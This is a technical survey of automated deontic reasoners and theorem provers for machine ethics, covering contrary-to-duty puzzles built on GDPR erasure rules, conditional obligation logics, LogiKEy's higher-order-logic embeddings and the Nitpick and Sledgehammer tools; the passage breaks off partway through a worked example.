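# Automated deontic reasoners and theorem provers for machine ethics

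## What a deontic reasoner computes

A deontic reasoner is a program that works out what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Given a set of norms in a formal language and a description of a situation, it returns a verdict, ideally with a proof or counterexample that a person can inspect. The name comes from deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies obligation and permission. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law first tried to build such programs in the 1980s. In the 2000s, researchers in machine ethics, the effort to build machines that choose ethically acceptable actions, took up the idea as a way to keep robots and software agents within rules that people have chosen.

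Take a company that holds personal data about a customer. In the terms of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, the company is a "controller", and it needs a lawful basis, such as the customer's consent, for whatever it does with the data. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, in *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure*, built a small test case around this duty. In plain words it runs:

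1. The controller must process personal data lawfully.
2. If the controller has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them.
3. If the controller has processed data lawfully, it must keep them.
4. The controller has processed these data unlawfully.

The first two rules come from the GDPR. Its Article 17, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, obliges the controller to erase data "without undue delay" on any of several grounds, and the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists unlawful processing among them. Rule 3 represents an agreement between the company and the customer, which has to coexist with the GDPR. The fourth line is a fact. Any human reader can see that the company should erase the data, but a machine needs a carefully designed logic to reach that conclusion without also reaching absurd ones.

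### Why the choice of logic matters

In deontic logic, O p means "p ought to be the case", and prohibition and permission are defined in terms of it. Something is forbidden (F p) when its negation is obligatory (O¬p), and permitted (P p) when its negation is not obligatory (¬O¬p).

Standard deontic logic, the simplest system, explains O through possible worlds. From any given world, some worlds count as ideal, meaning that everyone there does as they ought. O p is true when p holds in all of those ideal worlds. Two axioms govern the operator:

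- K: O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and p ought to be, then q ought to be.
- D: ¬(O p ∧ O¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. In terms of worlds, at least one ideal world always exists.

There are also two rules of inference. One is modus ponens (from p and p → q, infer q). The other lets us infer O p from a proof of p. It applies only to logical truths, so something is not obligatory merely because it happens.

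Let l stand for "the controller processes the data lawfully" and e for "the controller erases the data". A natural translation of the four lines is O l, ¬l → O e, O(l → ¬e) and ¬l. Axiom K turns the third formula into O l → O¬e, and since O l holds, the company ought not to erase the data. But ¬l and the second formula give O e, so the company ought to erase the data. Axiom D rules out having both obligations, so the formulas contradict each other. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a prover working from these formulas will confirm any obligation. Benzmüller and colleagues report that even a duty to "kill the boss" followed.

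Rule 2 causes the difficulty because it is a contrary-to-duty norm, one that applies once someone has broken another norm. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm pointed out this problem in 1963. Such norms are common in law, since fines, damages and duties to repair all presuppose a breach.

The translation may be at fault, because it treats the two conditional rules differently. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, compared three ways of writing the same pattern, using a thief who ought not to steal, does steal, and ought to be punished if and only if he steals. The mixed translation is inconsistent, as above. Placing both conditionals inside the operator, as O(if theft, then punishment) and O(if no theft, then no punishment), restores consistency but makes the norm about punishing thieves redundant, because ideal worlds contain no theft and "if theft,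 then punishment" holds in them trivially. Worse, K still implies that the thief ought to go unpunished. Applied to the data rules, this version would require the company to keep data it ought to erase.

Their third version places both conditionals outside the obligation operator, so that if he steals, punishment is obligatory, and if he does not, its absence is obligatory. Furbach and colleagues prefer this version because it is consistent and gives the right verdict. But once the theft is on record, every sentence that begins "if he does not steal" is trivially true, so the norm protecting honest people has no effect. A reasoner could not use this version to derive what the company would have owed its customer if it had behaved properly.

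Logics of conditional obligation were designed for this problem. They take O(q/p), "given p, q ought to be the case", as a basic notion and rank worlds from better to worse. O(q/p) is true when q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. The data rules are then consistent, because one ranking can satisfy them all. In the best worlds overall, the company processes the data lawfully and keeps them, and in the best worlds where it has processed them unlawfully, it erases them. These logics still differ, for instance on whether unlawful processing alone turns O(e/¬l) into an unconditional duty to erase. In *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) expect the search for a most suitable deontic logic to stay open for quite some time, and conclude that a user should be able to swap one logic for another.

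### Tasks and the programs that do them

The same 2019 work distinguishes six tasks. Three are checks, and each has a companion task that explains a failure.

| Task | What it asks in the data case | Usual program |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment checking | Does a duty to erase these data follow from the rules? | Theorem prover |
| Non-entailment analysis | If not, what situation fits the rules without that duty? | Model finder |
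| Compliance checking | Does the company's conduct, or its next planned step, respect the rules? | Theorem prover |
| Non-compliance analysis | Why does it fail to? | Model finder |
| Consistency checking | Can all the rules hold together? | Model finder |
| Inconsistency analysis | Which smallest group of rules clashes? | Theorem prover |

A theorem prover searches for a derivation. Many provers work by refutation. They add the negation of the desired conclusion to the rules and try to show that no situation satisfies the whole set. Furbach and colleagues also use refutation to test whether a norm adds anything to a code. They replace the norm with its negation and run the prover, and a contradiction means that the rest of the code already implied the norm. A model finder searches instead for a concrete structure that makes all the formulas true. The two tools complement each other because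 a prover that returns nothing may only have run out of time, whereas a countermodel proves that the conclusion does not follow.

Compliance checking, which concerns what someone did, can be reduced to the same kind of search. *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning* (Furbach and Schon, 2014) does this for a card puzzle from psychology. In one version of the puzzle, people must spot breaches of the rule that nobody under 21 may drink beer. The program checks whether the observed world could be one of its own ideal worlds. If it could, everything obligatory in that world is also true in it, and nobody has broken a norm. The company fails this test because lawful processing is obligatory in its world and did not happen.

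Other kinds of program suit other kinds of question. An answer-set solver works on rules of the form "H holds if A holds and nothing shows that B does", plus constraints that exclude unwanted combinations. It returns the program's stable solutions, of which there may be several or none (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020, *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*). This makes it useful for dilemmas, where each solution can represent one admissible course of action. A model checker tests whether a property holds in every possible run of a system, or of a finite model of it. One proposed use is to check that an unmanned aircraft's decisions comply with the Rules of the Air. A rule engine applies rules to the facts of a case and lets stronger rules override weaker ones, which suits the layered exceptions in legal texts.

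### Double effect and the trolley cases

The data rules concern only what happens, but many moral principles also depend on how a harm comes about. The one that machine ethicists have repeatedly formalized is the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* summarizes it for the case of killing: causing a death as a side effect of pursuing a good end can be permissible, but killing an innocent person as a means to that end is wrong. In traditional Catholic applications, this prohibition has no exceptions.

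The usual statement of the doctrine of double effect has four conditions. The act must be good or at least neutral, the agent must not intend the bad effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must be great enough to compensate for the harm.

Two thought experiments from the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson serve as the standard test. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Both actions kill one person and save five, yet participants in numerous studies have tended to accept diverting the trolley and reject pushing the man.

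The doctrine separates the cases by the role of the one death. Throwing the switch would save the five even if the side track were empty, whereas the footbridge rescue needs the man's body. Philosophers dispute whether the doctrine explains people's judgments, but a reasoner that applies it needs more than the final outcomes, which are the same in both cases. Its input must also represent what causes what and which effects the agent's plan relies on. Standard deontic logic cannot express either, so later systems formalize the doctrine with event calculi, abduction, answer-set programs and agent programs.

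### Putting the reasoner in charge of a planner

In the design that Benzmüller and colleagues sketch, an ordinary AI planner proposes actions but does not carry them out directly. It first sends each proposal, or at least each critical one, to a separate ethical reasoner, along with pointers to the relevant data. The reasoner holds the formalized legal and moral rules and returns a judgment on whether the action is acceptable, with an explanation. The planner can be a neural network or a symbolic program, since how it arrived at the proposal makes no difference. One of their examples is a smart home, which handles its residents' personal data around the clock and could check its actions against the GDPR.

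*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) describes an earlier and stricter version of the idea. Its robots perform only actions that they can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by people. When automated reasoning reaches no verdict, the robot suspends its behavior while human overseers resolve the question. This leaves the robot idle whenever the prover times out or the ethical code doesn't cover the action. A filter that blocked only provably forbidden actions would let harmful ones through in those cases. Both kinds of filter check a description of the action, so an action that the planner has described incorrectly can pass even when the proof is valid.

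### From KED to the present families

In *KED* (1994), Artosi, Cattabriga and Governatori described a prover of the same name and could point to only a handful of earlier attempts at tractable deontic inference. The demand for it came from legal informatics. They argued in *An Automated Approach to Deontic Reasoning* that most researchers in that field had by then accepted that modal logic could model much of normative language, and that they therefore needed a practical way to compute with such a model.

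KED, written in the programming language Prolog, uses the tableau method, and its search for a proof always terminates. To prove a formula, it assumes the formula is false in some world, breaks that assumption into parts, and follows every branch until all of them end in contradictions or one can't be extended further. Distinctively, it labels every formula with the path of worlds leading to it, so two formulas contradict each other only when their labels can refer to the same world.

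For example, a reasoner needs axiom D to prove that if A is permitted or B is obligatory, then "A or B" is permitted. Suppose this formula is false. Then A is permitted or B is obligatory, but neither A nor B is true in any ideal world. If A is permitted, A is true in some ideal world, which is a contradiction. If B is obligatory, B is true in every ideal world, which is a contradiction only if at least one ideal world exists. Axiom D guarantees that one does.

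Artosi and colleagues conceded that many specialists thought standard deontic logic was too weak for law and could capture only "very general and unproblematic features" of normative reasoning. They offered KED as a base for richer systems. *A Tableau Methodology for Deontic Conditional Logics* (Artosi and Governatori, 2000) then extended KED's labels to a fragment of conditional logic.

The 2006 work by Bringsjord and colleagues brought the subject to robots. Part of their argument was about trust. Success on test cases does not guarantee good behavior on the next case, they reasoned, whereas a proof about the software does not depend on sampling. Their example is a hospital ward in an imagined 2020. Robot 1 could end a patient's life support to free organs for five others; robot 2 could delay another patient's costly pain medication to save money. There are four candidate ethical codes:

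- J obliges robot 1 to end life support.
- J* adds to J a duty on robot 2 to delay the medication.
- O obliges robot 2 not to delay the medication.
- O* adds to O a duty on robot 1 not to end life support.

The formalization also ranks the four combinations of actions, from both patients receiving proper care down to both suffering harm. The system then tests whether the best outcome provably follows from each code, and finds that it follows only from O*. Nothing in O is wicked, and it fails only because it leaves robot 1 unregulated.

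Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged that their scheme made no provision for situations in which someone, most likely a human colleague, has already failed in a duty. They spelled out Chisholm's contradiction using the example of a surgeon who ought to operate but does not. They were less worried about speed, guessing that a full theory for such a robot would hold no more than about four million formulas, which they thought existing provers could handle. They also advised against deploying robots in life-or-death settings where nobody can state the governing principles in clear English.

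The next step was to use a general-purpose prover instead of writing special ones. Furbach and colleagues translated standard deontic logic into a description logic, a language for defining concepts and the relations between them, and from there into the input format of Hyper, a first-order prover. The translation is close to a change of notation. "Obligatory" becomes "in all related worlds", "permitted" becomes "in some related world", and axiom D becomes the statement that every world has a related one. A follow-up, *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2015), applied Hyper to the hospital example. Hyper took 2.596 seconds to prove that if O* is in force, every ideal world has the best outcome. Pellet, an existing reasoner for description logics, took 2.548 seconds. The puzzle has only two robots and two possible actions. The result also covers only ideal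 worlds, meaning that the best outcome follows if both robots do as O* requires.

Since then, researchers have split by the tools they use. Benzmüller and colleagues took reuse further than the Hyper group had, defining whole deontic logics inside higher-order logic so that powerful general provers can run them. Bringsjord's group moved to a calculus that also covers belief, intention and time. Luís Moniz Pereira and his co-authors turned to logic programming with abduction, which works backward from a goal to the assumptions that would bring it about. Dyoub and colleagues trace a parallel line of work on answer-set programs that encode, among other things, Kant's categorical imperative. Louise Dennis and colleagues apply model checking to autonomous systems. Governatori, one of KED's three authors, later built reasoners for defeasible deontic logic, in which an obligation holds only until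 a stronger rule defeats it.

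## Embedding deontic logics in higher-order logic

Furbach and colleagues ran standard deontic logic on an existing prover by first translating every formula into another language. Benzmüller and colleagues instead define the deontic operators in the prover's own logic, so a user can enter O p directly. They call this technique shallow semantical embedding, and LogiKEy, their framework for designing deontic reasoners, is built around it. Their main argument is that embedding saves effort. Writing a prover and a model finder for each new deontic logic is slow work for specialists, whereas an embedding takes a page of definitions and benefits from every improvement that others make to the host prover.

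The host logic is classical higher-order logic (HOL), which goes back to Alonzo Church's 1940 theory of types. Every expression in HOL has a type. The embeddings need two basic types, o for truth values and i for possible worlds, and HOL forms function types from them. An expression of type i → o takes a world and returns true or false, so it is a predicate on worlds, or equivalently a set of worlds. The notation λw. (...) is the function that takes w and returns what follows the dot. For example, if l is a predicate on worlds, the function λw. ¬(l w) returns ¬(l v) when applied to a world v.

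Two programs, Isabelle/HOL and Leo-III, host the embeddings. Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant that can call automated provers through Sledgehammer and search for models with Nitpick. Leo-III is an automated prover for HOL that accepts many modal logics, and conditional deontic logic, as direct input. Proof assistants such as Lean and Coq have richer type systems, but Isabelle/HOL and Leo-III offered better automation when Benzmüller and colleagues chose their hosts.

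### Formulas as predicates on worlds

Whether the company processes its customer's data lawfully can differ from world to world. The embedding therefore treats l, "the controller processes the data lawfully", as a predicate of type i → o. The expression l w is true when the processing is lawful in world w. Every other formula gets the same type, and the connectives work world by world:

- ¬p becomes λw. ¬(p w)
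- p ∧ q becomes λw. (p w ∧ q w)
- p → q becomes λw. (p w → q w)
- O p becomes λw. ∀v. (R w v → p v)

The symbols of the deontic logic are on the left, and those of HOL are on the right. R links each world to its ideal worlds, so the last line is the usual truth condition for O. A formula p is valid when its predicate holds at every world, that is, when ∀w. (p w) is true.

From these definitions, a HOL prover can derive axiom K and the rule that turns a proof of p into a proof of O p. To get standard deontic logic, the designer adds the assumption that every world has an ideal world, ∀w. ∃v. R w v, and axiom D then follows as a theorem. The prover needs no special rule for obligation because the unfolded formulas use only ordinary quantifiers and connectives. Isabelle hides the unfolding by default, so users read and write deontic formulas.

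### Quantifiers

Legal rules speak of all controllers and all data, and a special-purpose prover for propositional logic needs new machinery before it can handle them. In HOL the machinery is already there. HOL treats ∀x. p x as shorthand for Π(λx. p x), where Π is a constant that tests whether a predicate is true of everything of its type. The λ does all the binding of variables. An embedding needs just one more definition, a version of Π that also keeps track of the world:

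Π′ = λΦ. λw. Π(λx. Φ x w)

Suppose that L d means "the controller processes data item d lawfully". The norm that all data ought to be processed lawfully, O(∀d. L d), then unfolds in three steps:

1. O(Π′ L)
2. λw. ∀v. (R w v → (Π′ L) v)
3. λw. ∀v. (R w v → ∀d. L d v)

The definition can leave the type of x open, so the same line of code covers quantification over data items, people, and properties of people. Ethical theories sometimes need to quantify over properties, as the formalization of Alan Gewirth's moral theory did.

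Quantifiers defined this way range over the same objects in every world. This can matter in law, because the rules still quantify over a record that a company ought never to have created, even in the ideal worlds. A designer who wants each world to have its own set of objects can define restricted quantifiers in a few more lines.

### Åqvist's system E

Standard deontic logic breaks down on the data rules, so the embedding of system E, a conditional obligation logic by the philosopher Lennart Åqvist, matters more for this subject. A model of E, called a preference model, consists of a set of worlds, a betterness relation, and a record of which atomic statements hold in each world. R now stands for betterness, so R w y means that w is at least as good as y. As before, O(q/p) requires q to hold in all the best p-worlds, the worlds where p holds. In E, the best p-worlds are the optimal ones,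 meaning those at least as good as every p-world. E also has an operator □p, read "p is settled", which is true when p holds in every world. The unconditional O q abbreviates O(q/⊤), where ⊤ is a statement that is always true.

In HOL the whole truth condition for conditional obligation becomes one term:

O = λq. λp. λx. ∀w. ((p w ∧ ∀y. (p y → R w y)) → q w)

The part before the last arrow picks out the optimal p-worlds, and the part after it requires q to hold there. To encode the rule that the controller must erase unlawfully processed data, O(e/¬l), put e for q and ¬l for p:

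λx. ∀w. ((¬(l w) ∧ ∀y. (¬(l y) → R w y)) → e w)

Validity places ∀x in front of this. Since x occurs nowhere in the body, the quantifier can go, which leaves:

∀w. ((¬(l w) ∧ ∀y. (¬(l y) → R w y)) → e w)

In words, the controller erases the data in any world that contains unlawful processing and is at least as good as every other such world. The variable x disappears because the ranking of worlds does not depend on the world at which the obligation is evaluated, so an obligation in E holds in every world or in none.

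Three worlds are enough to test the formula. In world a, the company processes the data lawfully and keeps them. In b and c it processes them unlawfully, but it erases them in b and keeps them in c. Let a be better than b and b better than c, with each world at least as good as itself. Only b is optimal among the unlawful worlds, and the company erases the data there, so O(e/¬l) is true. O l is true because a is the best world overall, and O(¬e/l), the rule about keeping lawfully processed data, is true for the same reason.

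Now suppose that c is the actual world. We would like to derive that the company ought to erase the data, but O e is false in this model because the best world overall is still a. E supports only the conditional duty. To determine what is obligatory given the facts, a program built on E must itself put those facts into the condition.

The encoding of E uses two notions of validity to keep obligations from becoming trivial. Norms hold globally, at all worlds, while the facts of a case, such as ¬l, hold locally, at one designated actual world. If ¬l were instead declared true in every world, the conditions ¬l and ⊤ would coincide, and O e would follow. But O l would still require all the best worlds to be lawful, and no lawful worlds would remain. There could then be no best world, and every obligation would hold trivially.

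E puts no condition on the betterness relation, so the set of best worlds can also be empty when nobody has made a mistake. Worlds might improve without end, or two top worlds might be incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, therefore encode a second reading of "best", on which a p-world qualifies if no p-world is strictly better. Incomparable top worlds then count as best, but an endless sequence of better worlds still has no best member. To handle that case, a designer can use Åqvist's stronger system F, which assumes that there is a best p-world whenever p is possible and therefore rules out conflicting obligations under any possible condition. The philosopher David Lewis rejected that assumption and proposed a different truth condition. Parent and Benzmüller encode his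 condition too, and they confirm in Isabelle that all three versions agree when the betterness relation has all the usual properties.

Switching from one version to another means editing a definition. The original Isabelle encoding of E takes about 30 lines, including the connectives, the quantifiers and both notions of validity. In the later version, automated provers confirm that the axioms of E hold, and some of these proofs take only a few milliseconds.

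### What faithfulness guarantees

Even a 30-line embedding can be wrong, so Benzmüller and colleagues require a proof of faithfulness for each logic and treat it as their main criterion of success. The theorem for E is that a formula is valid in all preference models if and only if its translation is valid in HOL. If an invalid formula had a valid translation, the reasoner would derive duties that E does not support, and if a valid formula had an invalid translation, the reasoner would miss duties that E does support. The proof shows how to turn any preference model into a model of HOL that makes the same formulas true, and vice versa.

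"Valid in HOL" here means true in every Henkin model, where a function type need not contain every possible function. Henkin models are used because they allow complete proof systems, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out for the standard models of HOL.

The theorem has a pen-and-paper proof, which Benzmüller and colleagues point out does not rule out bugs in the implementation. They also recommend benchmark tests. The theorem covers propositional E, but the Isabelle file adds quantifiers, which the data rules use. It does not guarantee that a prover will find a proof in reasonable time. It also shows only that the encoding matches E. If E is the wrong logic for data protection law, or if someone has mistranslated an article of the GDPR, a faithful embedding will reproduce the error.

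### Deep embeddings and machine-checked faithfulness

The faithfulness proof for E was done on paper because the theorem cannot be stated in HOL with a shallow embedding. A faithfulness theorem makes a claim about all formulas of the embedded logic, but a shallow embedding represents O p directly as a predicate on worlds and does not preserve the formula's syntax.

A deep embedding declares a data type of formulas, in which each formula is an atom, a negation, an implication or a modal operator applied to a formula. A recursive function then computes whether a given formula is true at a given world of a given model. This allows proofs by induction on the structure of formulas, but automated provers perform less well with such definitions.

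*Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (Benzmüller, 2025) defines deep and shallow embeddings of propositional modal logic in one Isabelle development. The shallow embedding has a heavyweight and a lightweight version. In the heavyweight version, a formula is a function of everything its truth depends on: the set of worlds, the relation between them, the valuation of the atoms and the current world. The lightweight version keeps only the current world as an argument and treats the rest as fixed constants, as in the embeddings described above. A short recursive function maps each deep formula to its shallow counterparts, and Isabelle proves automatically, by induction, that the deep formula and its counterparts are true at the same worlds. A person must still check that the deep embedding matches the textbook definition, but the two correspond almost line by line.

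Benzmüller also compared automated proof search in the three styles. On 38 valid statements, Sledgehammer found proofs for 36 in the lightweight version, 34 in the heavyweight version and 32 in the deep one. Another test was to determine in which of eight modal logics each of ten formulas is valid. The lightweight version settled every case when the logics were specified by conditions on the relation between worlds. The heavier versions do worse because their formulas unfold into much longer ones. These are small textbook problems in plain modal logic, so they are weak evidence about performance on large rule sets, but the results support Benzmüller's proposal to reason in the lightweight embedding and use the deep one to certify it.

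Quantifiers make certification harder. *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) extends the method to first-order modal logic. Because their deep embedding stores variables by name, Benzmüller and Kirchner had to formalize rules, not needed in the propositional case, for substituting one variable for another without changing a formula's meaning.

In Benzmüller and Kirchner's lightweight embedding, the quantifiers range over variable names, which are natural numbers, and each name stands for an individual. An uncountable domain has more individuals than there are names, so a quantifier in the lightweight embedding would leave out some individuals that its deep counterpart includes. The Löwenheim-Skolem theorem addresses this problem because it implies that every model with such a domain contains a countable part in which exactly the same formulas are true. Benzmüller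 and Kirchner proved a version of the theorem for modal logic in about 350 lines of Isabelle, and used it to show that a formula is valid in the deep embedding exactly when it is valid under every interpretation of the lightweight one. A user can now prove a statement in the more convenient lightweight embedding and transfer it to the deep one in one line.

The result assumes that all worlds share the same individuals, and Benzmüller and Kirchner leave varying domains to future work. Neither paper treats conditional obligation. A machine-checked version of the pen-and-paper proof for E would need a deep embedding of preference models.

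### LogiKEy's three layers

An embedded logic is only the foundation of a reasoner. LogiKEy divides the work into three layers, all of them resting on HOL:

- Layer 1 holds the logics and combinations of logics.
- Layer 2 holds the domain theories, meaning the formalized laws or moral principles.
- Layer 3 holds the applications, such as a component that checks the proposed actions of a smart home or a car.

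At layer 1, the designer picks a logic and a semantics for it, encodes the semantics in HOL, tests the encoding with provers and model finders, proves faithfulness, and looks at what the logic implies. At layer 2, the designer studies the legal or ethical text before formalizing it, to determine how much detail the application needs, which concepts and relations the text mentions, whether it quantifies over people or things, and whether it mixes obligation with other notions such as time or necessity. The answers determine which logic to import from layer 1. At layer 3, the designer connects the reasoner to the system it will govern and tests offline whether it answers sample queries correctly and fast enough.

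The order is not strict, since a problem at a higher layer may require the designer to return to a lower one. For example, the data rules contradict each other when written in standard deontic logic. The problem is the logic rather than the rules, so rewording them at layer 2 would not fix the cause. The designer instead returns to layer 1, replaces standard deontic logic with E, and restates the rules with conditional obligations. Slow proofs can also require going back, for instance to a simpler level of abstraction. In most other deontic reasoners the logic is built into the program, so changing it would mean writing a new program.

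Vague legal language is harder to formalize. A controller must erase data "without undue delay", and no choice of logic determines how many days that allows. Benzmüller and colleagues accept that LogiKEy does not remove this problem, but the designer can formalize several readings and compare their consequences.

Some layers are more developed than others. Benzmüller and colleagues had embedded several logics and formalized an ambitious ethical theory, but the layer 3 applications to autonomous cars and smart homes were still only planned. The uses they document are in research and teaching, including courses in Berlin and Luxembourg where students modify existing deontic logics and see what changes.

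### Norms without truth values

Layer 1 covers four main approaches to obligation. *Discursive Input/Output Logic* (Farjami, 2020), a doctoral thesis from Luxembourg, brings together Isabelle embeddings of all four.

| Logic | How it explains an obligation | State of the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | It holds in every ideal world | Faithful, also with quantifiers |
| Carmo and Jones's logic | It is ideal in principle, or given the options that remain open | Faithful |
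| Åqvist's system E | It holds in the best worlds that meet the condition | Faithful |
| Input/output logic | A procedure derives it from explicit norms and the facts | Several versions; constrained output added in 2026 |

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, starts from the view that norms are neither true nor false. One can follow or break the instruction "Erase unlawfully processed data", but not verify it. The logic therefore represents a norm as a pair (a, b), read as "if a, then b is required", and a normative system as a set of such pairs. It takes facts as input and uses the pairs to derive obligations as output.

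Input/output logic is awkward to embed shallowly, because a shallow embedding copies the conditions under which a formula is true at a world. Input/output logic represents a norm as a pair of a condition and an obligation, which has no such truth conditions. The pair gets its meaning from a procedure that closes the set of norms under certain rules and then finds what the facts trigger. Makinson and van der Torre defined four basic versions of this procedure. All four let a norm apply under more specific conditions, let weaker statements follow from an output, and join separate outputs with "and". The second version adds reasoning by cases, the third feeds outputs back in as inputs, and the fourth does both. The early HOL embeddings translated the procedures into modal logic, with a separate encoding for each, and the first experiments covered only the first two versions.

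In *Constrained Input/Output Logic in HOL*, a July 2026 workshop paper, Farjami and Pasetto use algebra to handle all four in the same way. For any input a, they define ◇a as the conjunction of all the outputs that the norms directly require. Something is then required given a exactly when it follows from ◇a. This puts norms back into a form that HOL can use, because ◇ turns one predicate into another, as a modal operator does.

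Each of the four procedures corresponds to simple conditions on such an operator. Reasoning by cases, for example, corresponds to ◇(a ∨ b) = ◇a ∨ ◇b. The embedding uses the operator with the logically weakest values among those that meet the conditions and give at least the direct outputs. A weaker statement has fewer consequences, so this choice adds no obligations beyond those the rules require. The usual inference rules of input/output logic then follow as theorems in Isabelle.

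Their test case is Chisholm's puzzle, which has the same structure as the data rules. In input/output logic, the data rules become the pairs (⊤, l), (l, ¬e) and (¬l, e), with ¬l as the input. Under the third procedure, the first pair yields l. The procedure reuses outputs as inputs, so l triggers the second pair and yields ¬e. The fact ¬l triggers the third pair and yields e. The output contains a contradiction, so everything again becomes obligatory, and plain input/output logic with reusable outputs does no better on this example than standard deontic logic.

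Makinson and van der Torre had fixed this in 2001 by adding constraints, and Farjami and Pasetto's main addition is to bring that fix into HOL. The constrained procedure finds the largest subsets of the norms whose output is consistent with a given set of statements, here the facts themselves. When several subsets qualify, a cautious reasoner accepts only the obligations that all of them produce, and a credulous one accepts any obligation that at least one produces. In the data case, the procedure drops the pair (⊤, l) because its output l contradicts the fact ¬l. The other two pairs yield e, so the company ought to erase the data. If the company had processed the data lawfully, all three pairs would stay in force and it would have to keep the data.

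So constrained input/output logic derives the plain duty to erase, which E does not. But to do this it sets the broken norm aside, so the duty to process lawfully no longer appears among the outputs. This answer would suit a company that wants to know what to do next, but an auditor who needs a record of the breach would be better served by E, in which O l remains true throughout.

The embedding also requires more trust than the modal ones, which consist of definitions, with at most an assumption about the relation between worlds. Farjami and Pasetto postulate their operators as axioms and justify these axioms by an algebraic theorem from earlier work. In the example, Isabelle proves that the reduced set of norms is the right one only by assuming that the set's output is consistent in the case of a breach, and the result for the compliant case rests on a similar assumption about the full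 set. A person can see that both assumptions are reasonable for three norms, but for a long statute a designer would want the machine to establish consistency.

### The objection from undecidability

Many researchers in knowledge representation distrust HOL because it is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine, for every formula, whether it is valid. They prefer small, specialized logics with guaranteed answers.

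Benzmüller and colleagues reply that a problem's difficulty depends on its formula, not on how much the host language can express. The embedding turns an easy modal problem into an easy HOL problem. For instance, the claim that O(p ∧ q) is valid unfolds into ∀w. ∀v. (R w v → (p v ∧ q v)). This formula belongs to the guarded fragment of first-order logic, in which a relation such as R w v restricts the quantifiers, and validity in that fragment is decidable. The host systems can exploit this by passing suitable problems to fast propositional solvers and first-order provers.

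The reply works well for propositional logics. System E is also decidable, although its conditional obligations do not unfold into guarded formulas. In the erasure rule above, the condition ¬(l y) restricts y without mentioning w. The rule needs only two variables for worlds, however, and first-order logic with only two variables is also decidable. A general-purpose prover may still not stop with an answer, since it need not contain a decision procedure for the relevant fragment.

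When rules quantify over people and data, as realistic legal rules do, there is no general guarantee that a prover will reach an answer. First-order logic is already undecidable, so a specialized first-order deontic prover would have the same limitation as HOL. Benzmüller and colleagues report that undecidability often did not prevent efficient experiments in their case studies.

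## Finding countermodels and contradictions in rule sets

People who test rule sets in Isabelle/HOL use Sledgehammer to search for a proof that a conclusion follows from the rules, and Nitpick to search for a situation in which the rules hold but the conclusion fails.

### How Nitpick builds a countermodel

Most "theorems" that people first type into a proof assistant seem to be false, usually because of a typo or a missing assumption. Blanchette and Nipkow, in *Nitpick*, presented a tool for catching such mistakes before anyone wastes time on a proof. To refute a formula, Nitpick searches for a finite structure that makes the formula's negation true:

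1. It picks a size for each basic type, for example two possible worlds.
2. It translates the negated formula into the language of Kodkod, a model finder that treats every predicate as a table.
3. Kodkod turns each possible entry in a table into a true-or-false variable, and each "for all" into a finite list of cases joined by "and". It passes the result to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of the variables that make a formula true.
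4. If the solver finds such values, Nitpick translates them back into worlds and predicates. If not, it tries another size.

In the data case with three worlds, the table for the betterness relation has nine entries, and the tables for "processes lawfully" and "erases" have three each, so the solver has 15 variables to set. Ten worlds would require 120. The number of variables grows much faster when a logic relates sets of worlds to each other, as Carmo and Jones's logic does. Its table of obligations has 16 entries for two worlds and more than a million for ten.

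If a formula has a finite counterexample, Nitpick finds it unless it runs out of time or memory. Rules that count days are harder because they involve the natural numbers, which no finite structure contains. Nitpick keeps only the numbers below some bound and treats the rest as undefined. If it can refute a claim only by assuming that the numbers stop at the bound, it labels the counterexample "potential" instead of "genuine".

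### How Sledgehammer finds a proof

*Hammering Away* (Blanchette, 2025), the manual for Sledgehammer, describes how the tool leaves the search for a proof to other programs. Sledgehammer first selects up to several hundred facts that look relevant to the goal, based partly on the symbols they share with it and partly on machine learning from earlier proofs. It sends these facts and the goal to outside provers such as E, Vampire and cvc5, which run in parallel for 30 seconds by default. When one of them succeeds, Sledgehammer tries to discard the facts the proof does not need. Isabelle then proves the goal again from the remaining facts, typically with a built-in prover called metis. Isabelle's kernel, the core program that accepts only valid steps, checks every inference in this second proof.

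An outside prover can make a mistake without harming the result, because Isabelle checks its output. Paulson pointed out in *Three Years of Experience with Sledgehammer* that this check allowed the tool to use even unsound translations. The finished proof is often a single line listing the rules it used, so the user can also see what a verdict depends on.

The kernel does not check countermodels, so the user has to trust Nitpick, Kodkod and the SAT solver, or check the countermodel by hand, which is easy when it has two or three worlds.

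| Answer | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nitpick finds a model of the rules | The rules can all hold together | Whether the model resembles any real case |
| Nitpick finds a genuine countermodel | The conclusion does not follow | Whether the rules should have implied it |
| Nitpick finds no model | No model exists at the sizes it fully searched | Whether a larger or infinite model exists |
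| Sledgehammer finds a proof | The conclusion follows | Whether the rules are consistent |
| Sledgehammer proves falsehood | The rules contradict each other | Which rule to change |
| Either tool times out | Nothing | Everything |

According to Isabelle's Nitpick manual (2010), a failed search for a model only indicates that the axioms might be unsatisfiable. Deriving a contradiction from the axioms proves that they are.

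### The data rules in standard deontic logic

Benzmüller and colleagues ran both tools on a fuller version of the data rules, with two data items, d1 and d2, and two people, Mary and Peter. The file contains six statements:

- Ownership: the GDPR protects data that belong to Europeans.
- Peter: d1 belongs to Peter, who is European.
- Lawfulness: if the GDPR protects an item, the controller ought to process it lawfully.
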